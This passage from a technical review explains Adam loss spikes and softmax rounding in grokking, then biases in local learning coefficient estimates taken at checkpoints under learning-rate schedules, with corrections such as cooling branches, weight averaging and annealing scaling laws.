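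Lucas Prieto and colleagues identified this problem in 2025 and called it *softmax collapse*. They thought that it stopped generalization and that slingshots might help the network avoid it. In *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026), Liu, Cao and colleagues concluded instead that softmax collapse causes the slingshots. The spikes disappeared when they computed only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic and kept the weights in 32-bit.

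Their explanation also covers the growing norm. The last layer has one weight vector for each class. In exact arithmetic, the gradients of the loss with respect to an example's logits sum to zero, so gradient descent leaves the average of these vectors unchanged. After softmax collapse, only the positive gradients are left, and they push this average away from the average feature vector. The features, in turn, move opposite to the average weight vector. Each movement strengthens the other, so both averages grow exponentially.

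This growth eventually reduces the margins of some unusual examples. When a margin falls below the rounding threshold, the missing gradient returns while v is still tiny. Hanqing Liu and colleagues calculated the first step with η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸. If the gradient jumps from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the average gradient becomes 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and √v becomes 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the weight moves by about 4 × 10⁻⁴. In a trained network, the last-layer updates at the spike clustered near plus and minus 4 × 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁵ beforehand. Each movement is smaller than η, but so many weights move at once that the loss returns to the level of random guessing.

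The researchers also forced the logit gradients to sum to zero, which removed the spikes without increasing precision. Their explanation of the norm growth relies on idealized assumptions about the features of a fully trained classifier, but both interventions directly support rounding as the cause.

These spikes differ from ordinary oscillation at the edge of stability. In a narrow network, Hanqing Liu and colleagues found instability both early and late in training, but only the late spikes disappeared in 64-bit arithmetic. The spikes Bai and colleagues found on the loss ½θ² cannot come from a softmax, because that loss doesn't include one. In both mechanisms, v is tiny when larger gradients appear.

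### The corrected loss

In the latest account, published in October 2026, Barron and colleagues removed the rounding error by computing the gradient directly as −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)). The numerator keeps its value even when the denominator rounds to 1. This eliminated slingshots without extra precision or a change to Adam, so it is a cleaner test of how slingshots affect grokking than raising ε.

With weight decay, slingshots hindered grokking. On addition modulo 31, networks with the corrected loss generalized sooner for all five random seeds and reached an average test accuracy of 100 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the standard loss. Without weight decay, a single spike could undo much of a network's learning. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, test accuracy had reached 61 per cent when a spike at about step 1,250 cut it to 23 per cent. With the corrected loss, accuracy rose smoothly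 to 85 per cent.

Barron and colleagues suggest that slingshots also help in a third situation, when a network normalizes its features before the last layer and has no weight decay. The output of such a network does not depend on the length of the earlier weights, so a spike that lengthens them only reduces the effect of later steps, like an accidental decay of the learning rate. This could explain the benefits that Thilak and colleagues observed. It would also mean that a run with a constant scheduled rate contains several hidden decays.

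The same work explains why the usual value of ε leads to trouble in 32-bit arithmetic. With weight decay, the margin stops growing when the gradients have shrunk to roughly the size of ε, which happens at

m ≈ log(1/ε)

For ε = 10⁻⁸ this limit is 18.4, just above the rounding threshold of 16.6. For ε = 10⁻⁷ it is 16.1, so the margin levels off before rounding becomes a problem. Higher precision does not always prevent the failure. At ε = 10⁻¹⁶ the margin tends toward 36.8, slightly above the 64-bit threshold of 36.7, and the standard loss failed there too. Neither η nor β₂ appears in this formula, so changing the learning-rate schedule changes when the margin reaches the threshold, but not whether it does.

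Visible slingshots are rare in ordinary training because weight decay limits the logits, and because minibatches nearly always include some examples with gradients large enough to keep v from collapsing. In an image classifier that Hanqing Liu and colleagues trained with minibatches of 256, about half the examples had a loss of exactly zero after a million steps, yet no slingshot occurred. In a language model with 110 million weights, about 3 per cent of the tokens in each batch had zero loss, often in fixed phrases such as "example.org". Computing that model's loss in 64-bit arithmetic made its logits grow faster, the opposite of what happened in the image classifiers, so rounding does not explain all late growth in logits.

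### Spikes from data and other sources

An unusual batch of data can also trigger a spike. Bai and colleagues recount that Chowdhery and colleagues reduced spikes in large models by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches around the spike. This shows that the batches mattered, but v may have mattered too. Igor Molybog and colleagues found that v in a model's early layers could decay almost to zero before a large gradient set off a spike. In that case, an unusual batch would produce the large gradient, and the decayed v would turn it into a damaging step.

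The size of that step depends strongly on β₂. Suppose that a weight's gradients have been negligible for a long time and that a larger, constant gradient then appears. After k steps, ignoring ε, the weight moves by

η (1 − β₁ᵏ) / √(1 − β₂ᵏ)

per step. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this is 3.2η at the first step and about 6.5η at its largest. With β₂ = 0.95, it starts at 0.45η and never exceeds about 1.1η. The same batch could therefore cause a spike at one setting and go unnoticed at the other.

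Low precision outside the loss calculation can also cause spikes. Hanqing Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that traced instabilities to rounding in matrix multiplication and in Flash Attention, a fast method for computing a transformer's attention. Correcting the final layer's softmax would not remove these instabilities.

| Source of the spike | What to look for beforehand | Change that should remove it |
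|---|---|---|
| Decay of v | Gradients shrink in some layers and v falls by about β₂ per step | Lower β₂ or higher ε |
| Rounding in the loss | Many examples have a loss of exactly zero | Corrected loss, or higher precision in the loss |
| Unusual data | The spike follows a particular batch | Skipping that batch |
| Rounding elsewhere | No common sign | Higher precision in the affected operation |

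These sources can combine, so removing one may prevent a spike that also depended on another. Raising ε is a particularly poor way to tell them apart because it shrinks the update from any gradient that arrives when v is small.

### What remains after a spike

Even if the weights returned to their earlier values, the optimizer state would be different. Suppose that gradients normally have size √v and a single gradient is 100 times larger. At β₂ = 0.999, this multiplies v by 11 and makes later steps about 3.3 times shorter. v then takes about 2,300 steps to fall to twice its old value. At β₂ = 0.95, the steps become 22 times shorter, but v falls to twice its old value in about 120 steps. One bad batch can therefore cause a plateau while the scheduled learning rate stays constant.

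The weights usually change too. Thilak and colleagues found that the layers before the classifier were further from their starting point after a slingshot. In Hanqing Liu and colleagues' experiments, the weight norms stayed about the same after the spike, but the average features and the logits quickly fell back to their levels before the runaway growth. Liu and colleagues suspect that the large step disrupts the alignment between the weights and patterns in the inputs, though they did not test this.

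A network may perform better or worse after a spike. Bai and colleagues trained small transformers on 1,800 sequences and compared training and test loss around each spike. After some spikes, both losses resumed their earlier decline. After others, the test loss of an overfitted model fell rapidly. In other cases, the test loss stopped improving while the training loss continued to fall, or neither loss recovered. The curvature along the gradient had crossed the limit in every case, so the crossing could not be used to predict the outcome.

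A fall in test loss shows that the network treats new examples differently, which training loss alone cannot show. In the modular division experiments of Hanqing Liu and colleagues, test accuracy jumped at each slingshot and reached 100 per cent after 500,000 training steps. Rounding and Adam's averages determined when those jumps occurred, but the network still learned to divide pairs it had never seen. To find out whether it switched to a new method at a spike or improved one it was already using, researchers would have to examine its internal computation before and after the spike, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition.

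## How the schedule and optimizer bias local learning coefficient estimates

To find out whether a network's solution changed at a spike or during a decay, researchers often estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) at checkpoints from the run. The LLC is a property of a minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint saved at a high learning rate usually has a higher loss than the nearby minimum. The standard estimator treats the checkpoint as the minimum anyway, so lowering the learning rate can change the estimate even if the weights stay near the same minimum.

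### The estimator and its settings

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC at a minimum w* as

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

where the average E runs over weights drawn near w* from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term in the exponent is the tempered posterior. The second acts as a spring that holds the samples near w*, and the localization strength γ sets its stiffness. To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to minibatch gradient steps:

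Δw = −(ε/2) [nβ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise of variance ε

Here ε is the step size and Lₘ is the loss on a minibatch of m examples. Each chain of steps starts at w*. Researchers usually discard the first part of a chain and average the loss over the rest. Elliott and colleagues point out that n and β affect the estimate only through their product.

Lau and colleagues set the inverse temperature β to 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found it easier to sample at a higher temperature and set nβ to m/log m, where m is the minibatch size. For a language model with about 3 million weights and minibatches of 100, that gives nβ = 21.7. They ran 20 chains of 200 steps with ε = 0.001 and γ = 100 (or 200, according to one of their tables). If the temperature is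 too high, and nβ therefore very small, the samples may cross into other basins, according to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

A common way to tune the sampler is to look for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays the same. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used this method to choose nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.00005, with 8 chains of 4,000 steps. The spring is so weak that the samples stay local mainly because the chains are short. At these settings, a direction of curvature 1 settles in about 1,300 steps, but one of curvature 0.1 would need about 13,000. A range of stable estimates suggests that the step size is reasonable, but it does not show whether the starting point was a minimum.

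### A checkpoint above the valley floor

The error from a misplaced starting point can be worked out exactly for one quadratic direction. Let the loss be ½ax², with the checkpoint at x₀ instead of at the minimum, and write t for nβ. The sampler then draws x from a density proportional to

exp(−½tax² − ½γ(x − x₀)²)

This is a bell curve with mean γx₀/(γ + ta) and variance 1/(γ + ta). The average loss is ½a times the sum of the variance and the squared mean. Subtracting the checkpoint's own loss, ½ax₀², and multiplying by t gives

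λ̂ = ½ · ta/(γ + ta) − ½tax₀² [1 − (γ/(γ + ta))²]

The first term is what the estimator returns at the true minimum, and it approaches the correct value of 1/2 when ta is much larger than γ. The second term comes from the displacement and is never positive. With a weak spring the square bracket is close to 1, and summing over all directions gives

λ̂ ≈ λ − nβ × (excess loss of the checkpoint)

The samples move toward the valley floor, where the loss is lower than at the checkpoint, so the average rise in loss is too small. A distance of one standard deviation of the samples, 1/√(ta), between the checkpoint and the floor along a direction is enough to reduce that direction's contribution to zero.

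Thermal loss is an excess of this kind, and for GPT-2-small it was about 0.066 at the full learning rate. If the spring is weak and the chains have fully settled, this excess would lower the estimate by about 1.4 at nβ = 21.7 and by about 4,800 at nβ = 72,000. These figures are only illustrative, because they combine one network's thermal loss with sampler settings from others. The next table shows how much the potential error depends on the settings.

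| Experiment | nβ | γ | Steps per chain | Largest shift for an excess loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 21.7 | 100 | 200 | −0.2 |
| Regression transformer, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 30 | 0.01 | 4,000 | −0.3 |
| Image classifier, Lau and colleagues | about 4,600 | 1 | 3,000 | −46 |

How much such a shift matters depends on the size of the estimate. If training gives every direction the same temperature T, then ax₀² averages T, and the formula gives a shift of between nβT and 2nβT times the first term, for any γ. The error is therefore serious only if T is close to the sampler's temperature or above it. The rough temperature inferred for GPT-2-small, 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, would lower the estimate by less than half a per cent even at nβ = 72,000.

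That temperature is correct only if the thermal loss is spread over 5 million directions, and no one has independently checked that number. If the same thermal loss of 0.066 came from only a thousand directions, they would together contribute about −4,300 at nβ = 72,000 instead of 500. The sign of the thermal bias is clear, but its relative size in real language models remains unclear.

### What a decay does to the estimate

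If a learning-rate decay removes an excess loss of ΔL, the measured loss falls by ΔL and the local learning coefficient estimate rises by up to nβΔL, even though the solution has not changed. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern at transitions between polygons, where the loss steps down as the estimate steps up.

An ordinary learning-rate decay can also appear to satisfy the condition for a Bayesian phase transition, n/log n = Δλ/ΔL, where n is the critical sample size. If the estimated λ appears to rise by nβΔL, the right-hand side equals nβ, which is a sampler setting. With β = 1/log n, the condition then holds at exactly the sample size that the researcher gave the estimator. Someone who applied it without first cooling the earlier checkpoints could conclude that the posterior was changing phase during the decay.

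A decay can also raise the estimate through the first term of the formula, because sharpness tends to increase as the learning rate falls and ta/(γ + ta) increases with the curvature a. At the language-model settings above, a direction of curvature 2 contributes 0.15 to the estimate and one of curvature 4 contributes 0.23, although both have an LLC of 1/2.

The displacement can explain only part of the lower LLC estimates that Lau and colleagues obtained for their image classifier at higher learning rates. Cross-entropy loss cannot be negative, so the excess loss is at most the training loss, which was close to zero in most of their runs. With a training loss of 0.001, the displacement would lower the estimate by at most 4.6. Flatter curvature at high learning rates could still have contributed, since the chains were too short to settle along flatter directions.

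Lau and colleagues also removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand, and report that these were too rare to change the curves. But negative estimates are most likely at checkpoints with a large excess loss, so discarding them in a run with a high learning rate would hide part of the bias.

### Checkpoints on a slope

A checkpoint may also be partway down a slope, as in the river direction of a valley. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates what happens when the loss is exactly linear with gradient g. The samples move downhill until the spring stops them, and the estimate is

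−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

A stiffer spring makes this less negative, but it also weakens the signal that the estimator is supposed to measure. In the limit of a very stiff spring, Cai's formula for a general quadratic loss gives

λ̂ ≈ (nβ/γ) (½ tr H − nβ‖g‖²)

where tr H is the sum of the curvatures. Raising γ shrinks both terms by the same factor. It makes the estimate more stable without changing the balance between curvature and slope, and what remains is a measure of total curvature instead of an LLC. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when chains escape or blow up, because an overly stiff spring can drown out the loss. Hoogland and colleagues used much stiffer springs for their language models.

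Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that most of their checkpoints were not local minima. They find it surprising that the estimator works far from a minimum, because the sampling chains should find directions in which the loss falls. With strong enough localization, however, their estimates were stable throughout training. They speculate that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of another function that has a critical point at the current weights. In their regression transformer, the LLC estimate and the curvature sometimes moved in opposite directions, so the estimate was not simply total curvature.

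A theorem in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) suggests what that other function might be. It compares an SGLD chain on the real data distribution with one on a truncated distribution that lacks some of the structure. If the difference barely affects the model's gradients, the two chains stay close together with high probability. A network that has not begun to learn a pattern could therefore have nearly the same estimate as a network at a minimum for data without that pattern. This would help explain sensible estimates on long plateaus, but it would not remove the bias from bouncing, which happens in steep directions where the gradients are large.

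Hoogland and colleagues also reset the random seed at each checkpoint, so every chain uses the same minibatches and noise. This smooths the curve of estimates over training without changing its overall shape. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, since a bias that changes gradually with the learning rate would also leave the curve smooth.

### Using the variance of the loss

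An estimator that Toru Imai proposed in 2019 avoids the reference loss altogether:

λ̂ = (nβ)² Var[Lₙ(w)]

Since the loss within one phase has variance λT², this recovers λ. Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so it does not matter how far the checkpoint's loss lies above the minimum. For one quadratic direction with a displaced checkpoint, Cai's general formula becomes

½ (ta/(γ + ta))² + t²a²γ²x₀²/(γ + ta)³

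The displacement term is now positive and vanishes as the spring weakens. It never exceeds about 30 per cent of nβ times the excess loss. On a linear slope, however, this estimator returns +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, the same size as the standard estimator's error but with the opposite sign. It also needs an accurate loss measurement at every sampled weight setting. Minibatch losses fluctuate even when the weights are fixed, and the estimator multiplies the variance of these fluctuations by (nβ)².

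Cai corrects for this by evaluating each sampled setting on several independent minibatches. The spread among those evaluations shows how much of the variance is noise, and Cai subtracts that amount. On a one-weight quadratic loss with artificial noise, where the LLC is 0.5, the raw variance gave 6.8 and the corrected estimator gave 0.58. Most of the remaining error comes from the sampler's finite step size, since the exact result at that step size is 0.55.

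Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using plain SGD at a constant learning rate of 0.01. With nβ = 10,000, the average results were:

| Epoch | Training loss | Standard estimate | Raw variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

At epoch 40, evaluation noise made up 77.5 per cent of the raw variance. The raw variance kept falling until epoch 100 in every run, so it did not show the turn in the corrected estimate, which reached a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28 to 39 per cent.

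The standard estimate was negative on average for the first eight epochs, as expected on a steep slope. It then rose steadily, but that rise is weak evidence about the solution. Between epochs 40 and 100 the estimate increased by 121, while the training loss fell by 0.053, which could account for an increase of up to 533 at this nβ. When Cai measured the same samples against the lowest loss along each chain instead of the loss at the checkpoint, the estimate fell by 26 over those epochs.

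The learning rate was constant, so a schedule cannot explain the rebound in the corrected variance. It is also unclear whether the rebound reflects a change of solution. It appeared in 19 of 20 comparisons across four spring strengths, but its size depended strongly on the spring strength. When Cai subtracted the part of the loss that followed the local slope, the rebound remained in only two of the five networks at the main setting. Cai therefore treats the curve as a diagnostic at a chosen scale, not as an LLC.

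### Tests where the answer is known

The best tests of these samplers use deep linear networks, whose LLCs can be calculated exactly. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) ran five samplers on such networks, the largest with about 100 million weights. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning was the most reliable, and it was accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. At the step sizes where plain SGLD had almost no average error, a significant fraction of its chains diverged.

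The errors also depended on where in weight space the chain started. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. RMSProp and an Adam-like sampler overestimated it at typical minima. If training moves the weights from one kind of minimum to the other, the sampler's error changes too, which distorts the measured change in the LLC.

Hitchcock and Hoogland repeated the comparison on attention heads in a small language model, where the true values are unknown. RMSProp gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSProp failed obviously, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. No theorem explains why any of these samplers works so well. The known guarantees assume that gradients do not grow too quickly with distance, and linear networks with more than one layer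 violate that assumption.

Every test point in the benchmark was an exact minimum, so the benchmark does not measure the bias in estimates taken at a checkpoint that is still bouncing around a minimum. Lau and colleagues also tested weights that SGD had found, and the estimates remained accurate. But they generated the targets for those networks without noise, so the minibatch noise would have vanished as the fit became exact, and the thermal loss with it.

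The step size introduces a further error that may change with the schedule. In a quadratic direction, finite steps widen the spread of the samples by a factor of

1 / (1 − q/2), with q = ε(ta + γ)/2

Like the thermal loss, the spread grows without limit as q approaches 2. With Hoogland and colleagues' language-model settings, q reaches 2 at a curvature of about 180. A learning-rate decay that lets the sharpness rise past this value would make the sampler diverge, even if it had worked well on earlier checkpoints.

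Minibatch noise in the sampler's gradients adds its own error. *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) separates this error from a step-size error that remains even with exact gradients. Elliott and colleagues list the magnitude of the step-size error at singular minima as an open problem.

### Where Adam's averages enter

Plain SGLD uses only the saved weights, so two checkpoints with the same weights but different optimizer states will have the same estimate. The optimizer state still matters because it helped determine the saved weights.

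A gradient spike could raise and then lower an LLC curve even while the scheduled learning rate stays constant. At β₂ = 0.999, a single gradient 100 times larger than usual shortens Adam's later steps by a factor of about 3.3. If the thermal loss of GPT-2-small fell in proportion, from 0.066 to 0.020, the LLC estimate would rise by up to 1.0 at nβ = 21.7 and by up to 3,300 at nβ = 72,000. The estimate would then fall again as Adam's running average of squared gradients recovered.

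The choice of optimizer can have a more lasting effect. SGD and Adam may stop at points of different curvature on the same set of minima, and the estimated LLC depends on the curvature even where the true LLC does not.

Running averages enter the estimate directly only if the sampler is preconditioned. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) write the SGLD update with an optional matrix A, which multiplies both the gradient step and the variance of the added noise. If A is fixed and the steps are small, it changes how quickly the sampler converges but not the distribution it converges to. They found that suitable preconditioning makes the estimate insensitive to rescalings of the weights that leave a ReLU network's function unchanged.

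With RMSProp, the preconditioner A changes as the chain moves, so exact sampling would require an additional correction. RMSProp computes its averages from the sampler's own gradients. The sampler uses Adam's averages from training only if a researcher loads them.

### Using the checkpoint's own predictions as the reference

The displacement error disappears if the checkpoint really is a minimum of the function being sampled. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, arrange this by replacing the ordinary loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the changed network's predictions are from those of the original checkpoint. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and cannot be negative. With a quadratic approximation, the estimate is

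½ Σᵢ tμᵢ/(γ + tμᵢ)

where the μᵢ are the curvatures of the divergence. This has the same form as the first term of the earlier formula, and there is no second term.

The new reference also changes what the estimate measures. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the divergence has the same curvature at every weight setting, so bouncing has no effect, but it can matter near a singular minimum. For example, the three-weight network f(x) = u(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) with a target of zero has an LLC of 1/2 at minima where only u is zero. If bouncing moves u slightly away from zero, matching the network's own predictions constrains two directions, and the LLC relative to those predictions is 1. The additional direction has a curvature of only about u², so it shows up in the estimate only if nβ is large.

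Ji and colleagues applied the method to the language model Pythia-1B on the task of closing nested brackets. They measured all 144 of the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks at each of its 154 public checkpoints. Standard SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the spring was stiff enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the spring. They therefore restricted sampling to a region where the predictions stayed almost the same and the divergence was very nearly quadratic.

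Even then, the estimate did not converge to a single value as nβ increased. The components' curvatures form a continuous range with no gap between constrained and free directions, so increasing nβ always adds more of them to the count. At high nβ, the estimate grew roughly as nβ to the power 0.6. A single estimate therefore depends on the chosen nβ, even with no displacement error.

Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in how much its removal affected the predictions, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Pairing each component's curvature with the typical removal effect across the whole model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50, so most of the association reflects a trend that the components share. Ji and colleagues controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, but not separately for the learning rate, which acts on every component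 at once and could contribute to such a trend.

The estimate at high nβ was more specific, with changes that had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own removal effect and 0.13 with the typical removal effect. For the 26 components that carry out the bracket task, however, the correlation with their own removal effects was only 0.09. Their influence grew mainly along directions that were already constrained, and counting constrained directions does not measure that growth.

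## Removing the schedule's share from checkpoint measurements

Researchers who look for training stages often have only one run, with checkpoints saved at different learning rates. They can still correct for much of the schedule's effect without changing that run. The most direct method is to train a copy of each checkpoint with a decaying learning rate before measuring it. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints takes less compute. Researchers can also use one of several formulas that predict how much the schedule contributes to the loss.

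### Cooling a copy of each checkpoint

To cool a checkpoint, researchers load its weights and optimizer state into a separate run, continue training on the data that came next in the original run, and lower the learning rate to zero over a fixed number of steps. They then measure the loss, the local learning coefficient (LLC) or a skill on the cooled copy. Cooling removes most of the bouncing and most of the bias that excess loss causes in LLC estimates.

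If the loss of a WSD run drops during the final decay only because thermal loss disappears, the curve of cooled losses continues smoothly through the start of that decay, since each earlier copy has already had its own decay. A change of solution in the middle of the constant phase would still show up in the cooled curve.

A branch copied from a checkpoint needs Adam's running averages as well as the weights. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, took checkpoints of a language model and changed the weights, the average gradient or the average squared gradient by about one part in 100,000. They then trained the altered and original copies on identical data. After 200 steps, the updates of the two copies differed on average by about half their size, whichever of the three the researchers had changed. Starting a branch with the averages reset to zero would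 be a far larger change than any of these.

The same experiment shows why individual answers are poor evidence. At one checkpoint, the tiny change in the weights altered 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, while accuracy stayed at 56.0 per cent. Two cooled copies of the same checkpoint could differ on just as many answers, so comparing average scores is safer, preferably over several branches.

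If a branch's learning rate falls linearly to zero over D steps, the branch progresses about as far as the main run would in D/2 steps. Branches of equal length therefore shift the whole constant-rate part of the cooled curve by the same amount, and a change that depends on the summed learning rate appears D/2 steps early. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, predict that a WSD run usually reaches its lowest final loss when the decay takes up 10 to 20 per cent of the steps. That rule suits training better than measurement, because later checkpoints would get longer branches and progress further. Very early checkpoints are a problem in any case, because a branch of 2,000 steps doubles the progress of a checkpoint from step 1,000.

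Researchers can check the length of the cooldown branch by cooling a few checkpoints for twice as long. If the longer cooldown lowers the loss further by only about as much as D/2 steps of ordinary training would, the shorter branch was long enough.

The compute required depends mainly on the number of branches. Tissue and colleagues consider a run of 100,000 steps with a cooled measurement every 1,000. If each decay takes up the last 10 per cent of the steps leading to its measurement, the run and its branches total 595,000 steps, almost six times the run itself. If each decay instead lasted 2,000 steps, the total would be about 300,000. Cooling only the checkpoints around a suspected boundary would take far fewer steps.

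A more serious problem is that the copy may learn something new during the decay. In Li, Wei and Ma's experiment with patched images, the network ignored the patch until the learning rate fell. Cooled copies from before that point might all recognize the patch, and the cooled curve would then place the change too early or miss it. Measuring the copy several times during its decay helps distinguish new learning from a drop in thermal loss, because thermal loss starts to fall soon after the rate does, whereas a newly learned skill may appear only below a particular rate.

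### Averaging recent weights

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints also reduces bouncing and requires no further training. If the checkpoints scatter independently around the same point on the valley floor and each has thermal loss H, the average of K checkpoints has thermal loss H/K. For GPT-2-small, averaging ten checkpoints would reduce the estimated thermal loss from 0.066 to about 0.007.

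Weights from successive steps are not independent, because a direction of curvature a takes roughly 1/(ηa) steps to lose track of its earlier position. For SGD with small steps, averaging over W successive steps leaves a thermal loss of about

H × 2/(ηaW)

provided that ηaW is large. With η = 0.1 and W = 10,000, the average retains 0.1 per cent of the thermal loss in a direction of curvature 2, but nearly 20 per cent where the curvature is 0.01. As with a fast decay, the less steep valley directions are the last to settle.

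*WSM* (2025) converts various decay shapes into checkpoint averages that approximate them. For example, a plain average of W checkpoints saved at successive steps approximates a linear decay to zero. The update that led to the first checkpoint is part of all W checkpoints, so it counts in full. An update halfway through the window is part of only half of them and counts half, and the last update counts 1/W. To approximate a square-root decay, which drops fastest at the start, the average must give earlier checkpoints more weight.

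Averaging weights only approximately matches decaying the learning rate, because a decaying run computes its later gradients at weights that are already less noisy. An average only combines updates made at the high learning rate, so the network never trains under low noise. This makes averages a useful check on decayed branches. A branch that starts W steps before a checkpoint and decays linearly until that checkpoint's step is about as far along in training as the average over those W steps. If the branch has a skill that the average lacks, the network may well have learned it because of the decay.

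Averaging can also fail if the river bends, because the average then lies off the valley floor, on the inside of the bend. For a gentle bend, this distance grows with the square of the window length and the resulting loss with the fourth power of the window length. Doubling the window halves the remaining thermal loss but multiplies the loss from the bend by 16. Averaging across a change of solution mixes two kinds of network, and the result may work worse than either. If the averaged network has a higher loss than every checkpoint in the average, that is a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a bend or a change of solution.

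The evidence on how well averaging replaces a real decay is mixed. *WSM* cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues in which merging checkpoints performed competitively with decay. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that schedule-free training, which uses weight averaging instead of a planned decay, did worse than WSD in experiments by Hägele and colleagues. On the theoretical side, *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* proves that in kernel regression, a linear model with very many features, the final weights of a suitably decayed run improve with more data at the same best rate that earlier work established for averaged SGD. That model has no competing phases, so it cannot show whether averaging preserves a change of solution.

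### Predicting the loss from the schedule

If the loss is the only measurement of interest, a formula can replace the extra runs. Tissue and colleagues found that the validation loss of a language model at step s closely follows

L(s) = L₀ + A S₁^(−α) − C S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates so far, and the first two terms describe ordinary progress. The *annealing area* S₂ describes the additional fall when the rate decreases. A reduction of Δη that took effect n steps ago contributes

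Δη (1 − λⁿ) / (1 − λ)

to S₂. The constant λ, usually between 0.99 and 0.999, determines how quickly the reduction takes effect. (It has nothing to do with the LLC.) At λ = 0.999, about 63 per cent of the effect arrives within 1,000 steps.

The delay is needed because the loss lags behind the schedule. When Tissue and colleagues lowered the learning rate and then raised it, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. Changing Adam's β₂ from 0.95 to 0.99 or 0.999 hardly altered the lag, so the running average of squared gradients does not seem to cause it. They do not identify the cause, but slow convergence along the flatter directions of the loss surface would produce such a lag.

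They fitted the law to a model with 594 million weights, not counting embeddings, trained with AdamW at a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.999. From one constant and one cosine run of 20,000 steps they obtained

L = 2.628 + 0.429 S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 S₂

This formula predicted runs of 60,000 steps on schedules it had not been fitted to, with a mean error of about 0.2 per cent. It does not describe warmup, because Tissue and colleagues compute both areas as if the rate had been constant from the start.

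Suppose this model trains at the peak rate until step 18,000 and then decays linearly to zero by step 20,000. S₁ grows from 3.6 to 3.8, which lowers the loss by 0.006, and the annealing term lowers it by another 0.047. The law therefore predicts that the loss falls by 0.053, from 2.840 to 2.787. If the rate had stayed constant, the predicted fall would be 0.012. If the measured drop is also about 0.053, the law accounts for all of it without a separate event.

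Suppose the loss falls by the same 0.053 between steps 10,000 and 10,500, while the learning rate is constant. The law predicts a drop of only 0.008. The remaining 0.045 is about eight times the typical prediction error, so the schedule does not explain the drop. A change of solution might explain it, but so might recovery from a spike, a larger batch size or different data.

The fitted law also gives a rough idea of how long a cooled branch should be:

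| Length of linear decay | Predicted fall from annealing | Ordinary progress during the branch |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.018 | 250 steps |
| 1,000 steps | 0.030 | 500 steps |
| 2,000 steps | 0.047 | 1,000 steps |
| 5,000 steps | 0.066 | 2,500 steps |
| Limit for very long decays | 0.082 | – |

On this estimate, a 2,000-step branch removes a little over half of the loss that a very long decay would. The exact shares depend on λ, and the law is least reliable at the end of a decay. It predicts that the loss keeps falling after the learning rate reaches zero, when the weights can no longer move.

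### A more accurate law and its errors

Luo and colleagues replace the exponential delay with a power law. Their *multi-power law* is

L(t) = L₀ + A (S₁ + S_W)^(−α) − B Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) [1 − (1 + C ηₖ^(−γ) Sₖ)^(−β)]

where S_W is the sum of the learning rates during warmup, S₁ the sum since then, and Sₖ the sum from step k to the current step t. Each reduction in the rate eventually lowers the loss by B times its size, and the square bracket describes how much of that effect has arrived. (Here β and γ are fitted exponents.)

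Luo and colleagues arrived at this form by cutting the learning rate abruptly. In one run it fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ after 8,000 steps. The extra fall in loss grew to about 0.09 over the next 3,000 steps, levelling off more slowly towards the end than an exponential would. The loss along a single direction of curvature settles exponentially, but many directions with widely varying curvatures can together produce a power law. Luo and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds for SGD on a quadratic loss with a single minimum, if its curvatures and noise follow power laws.

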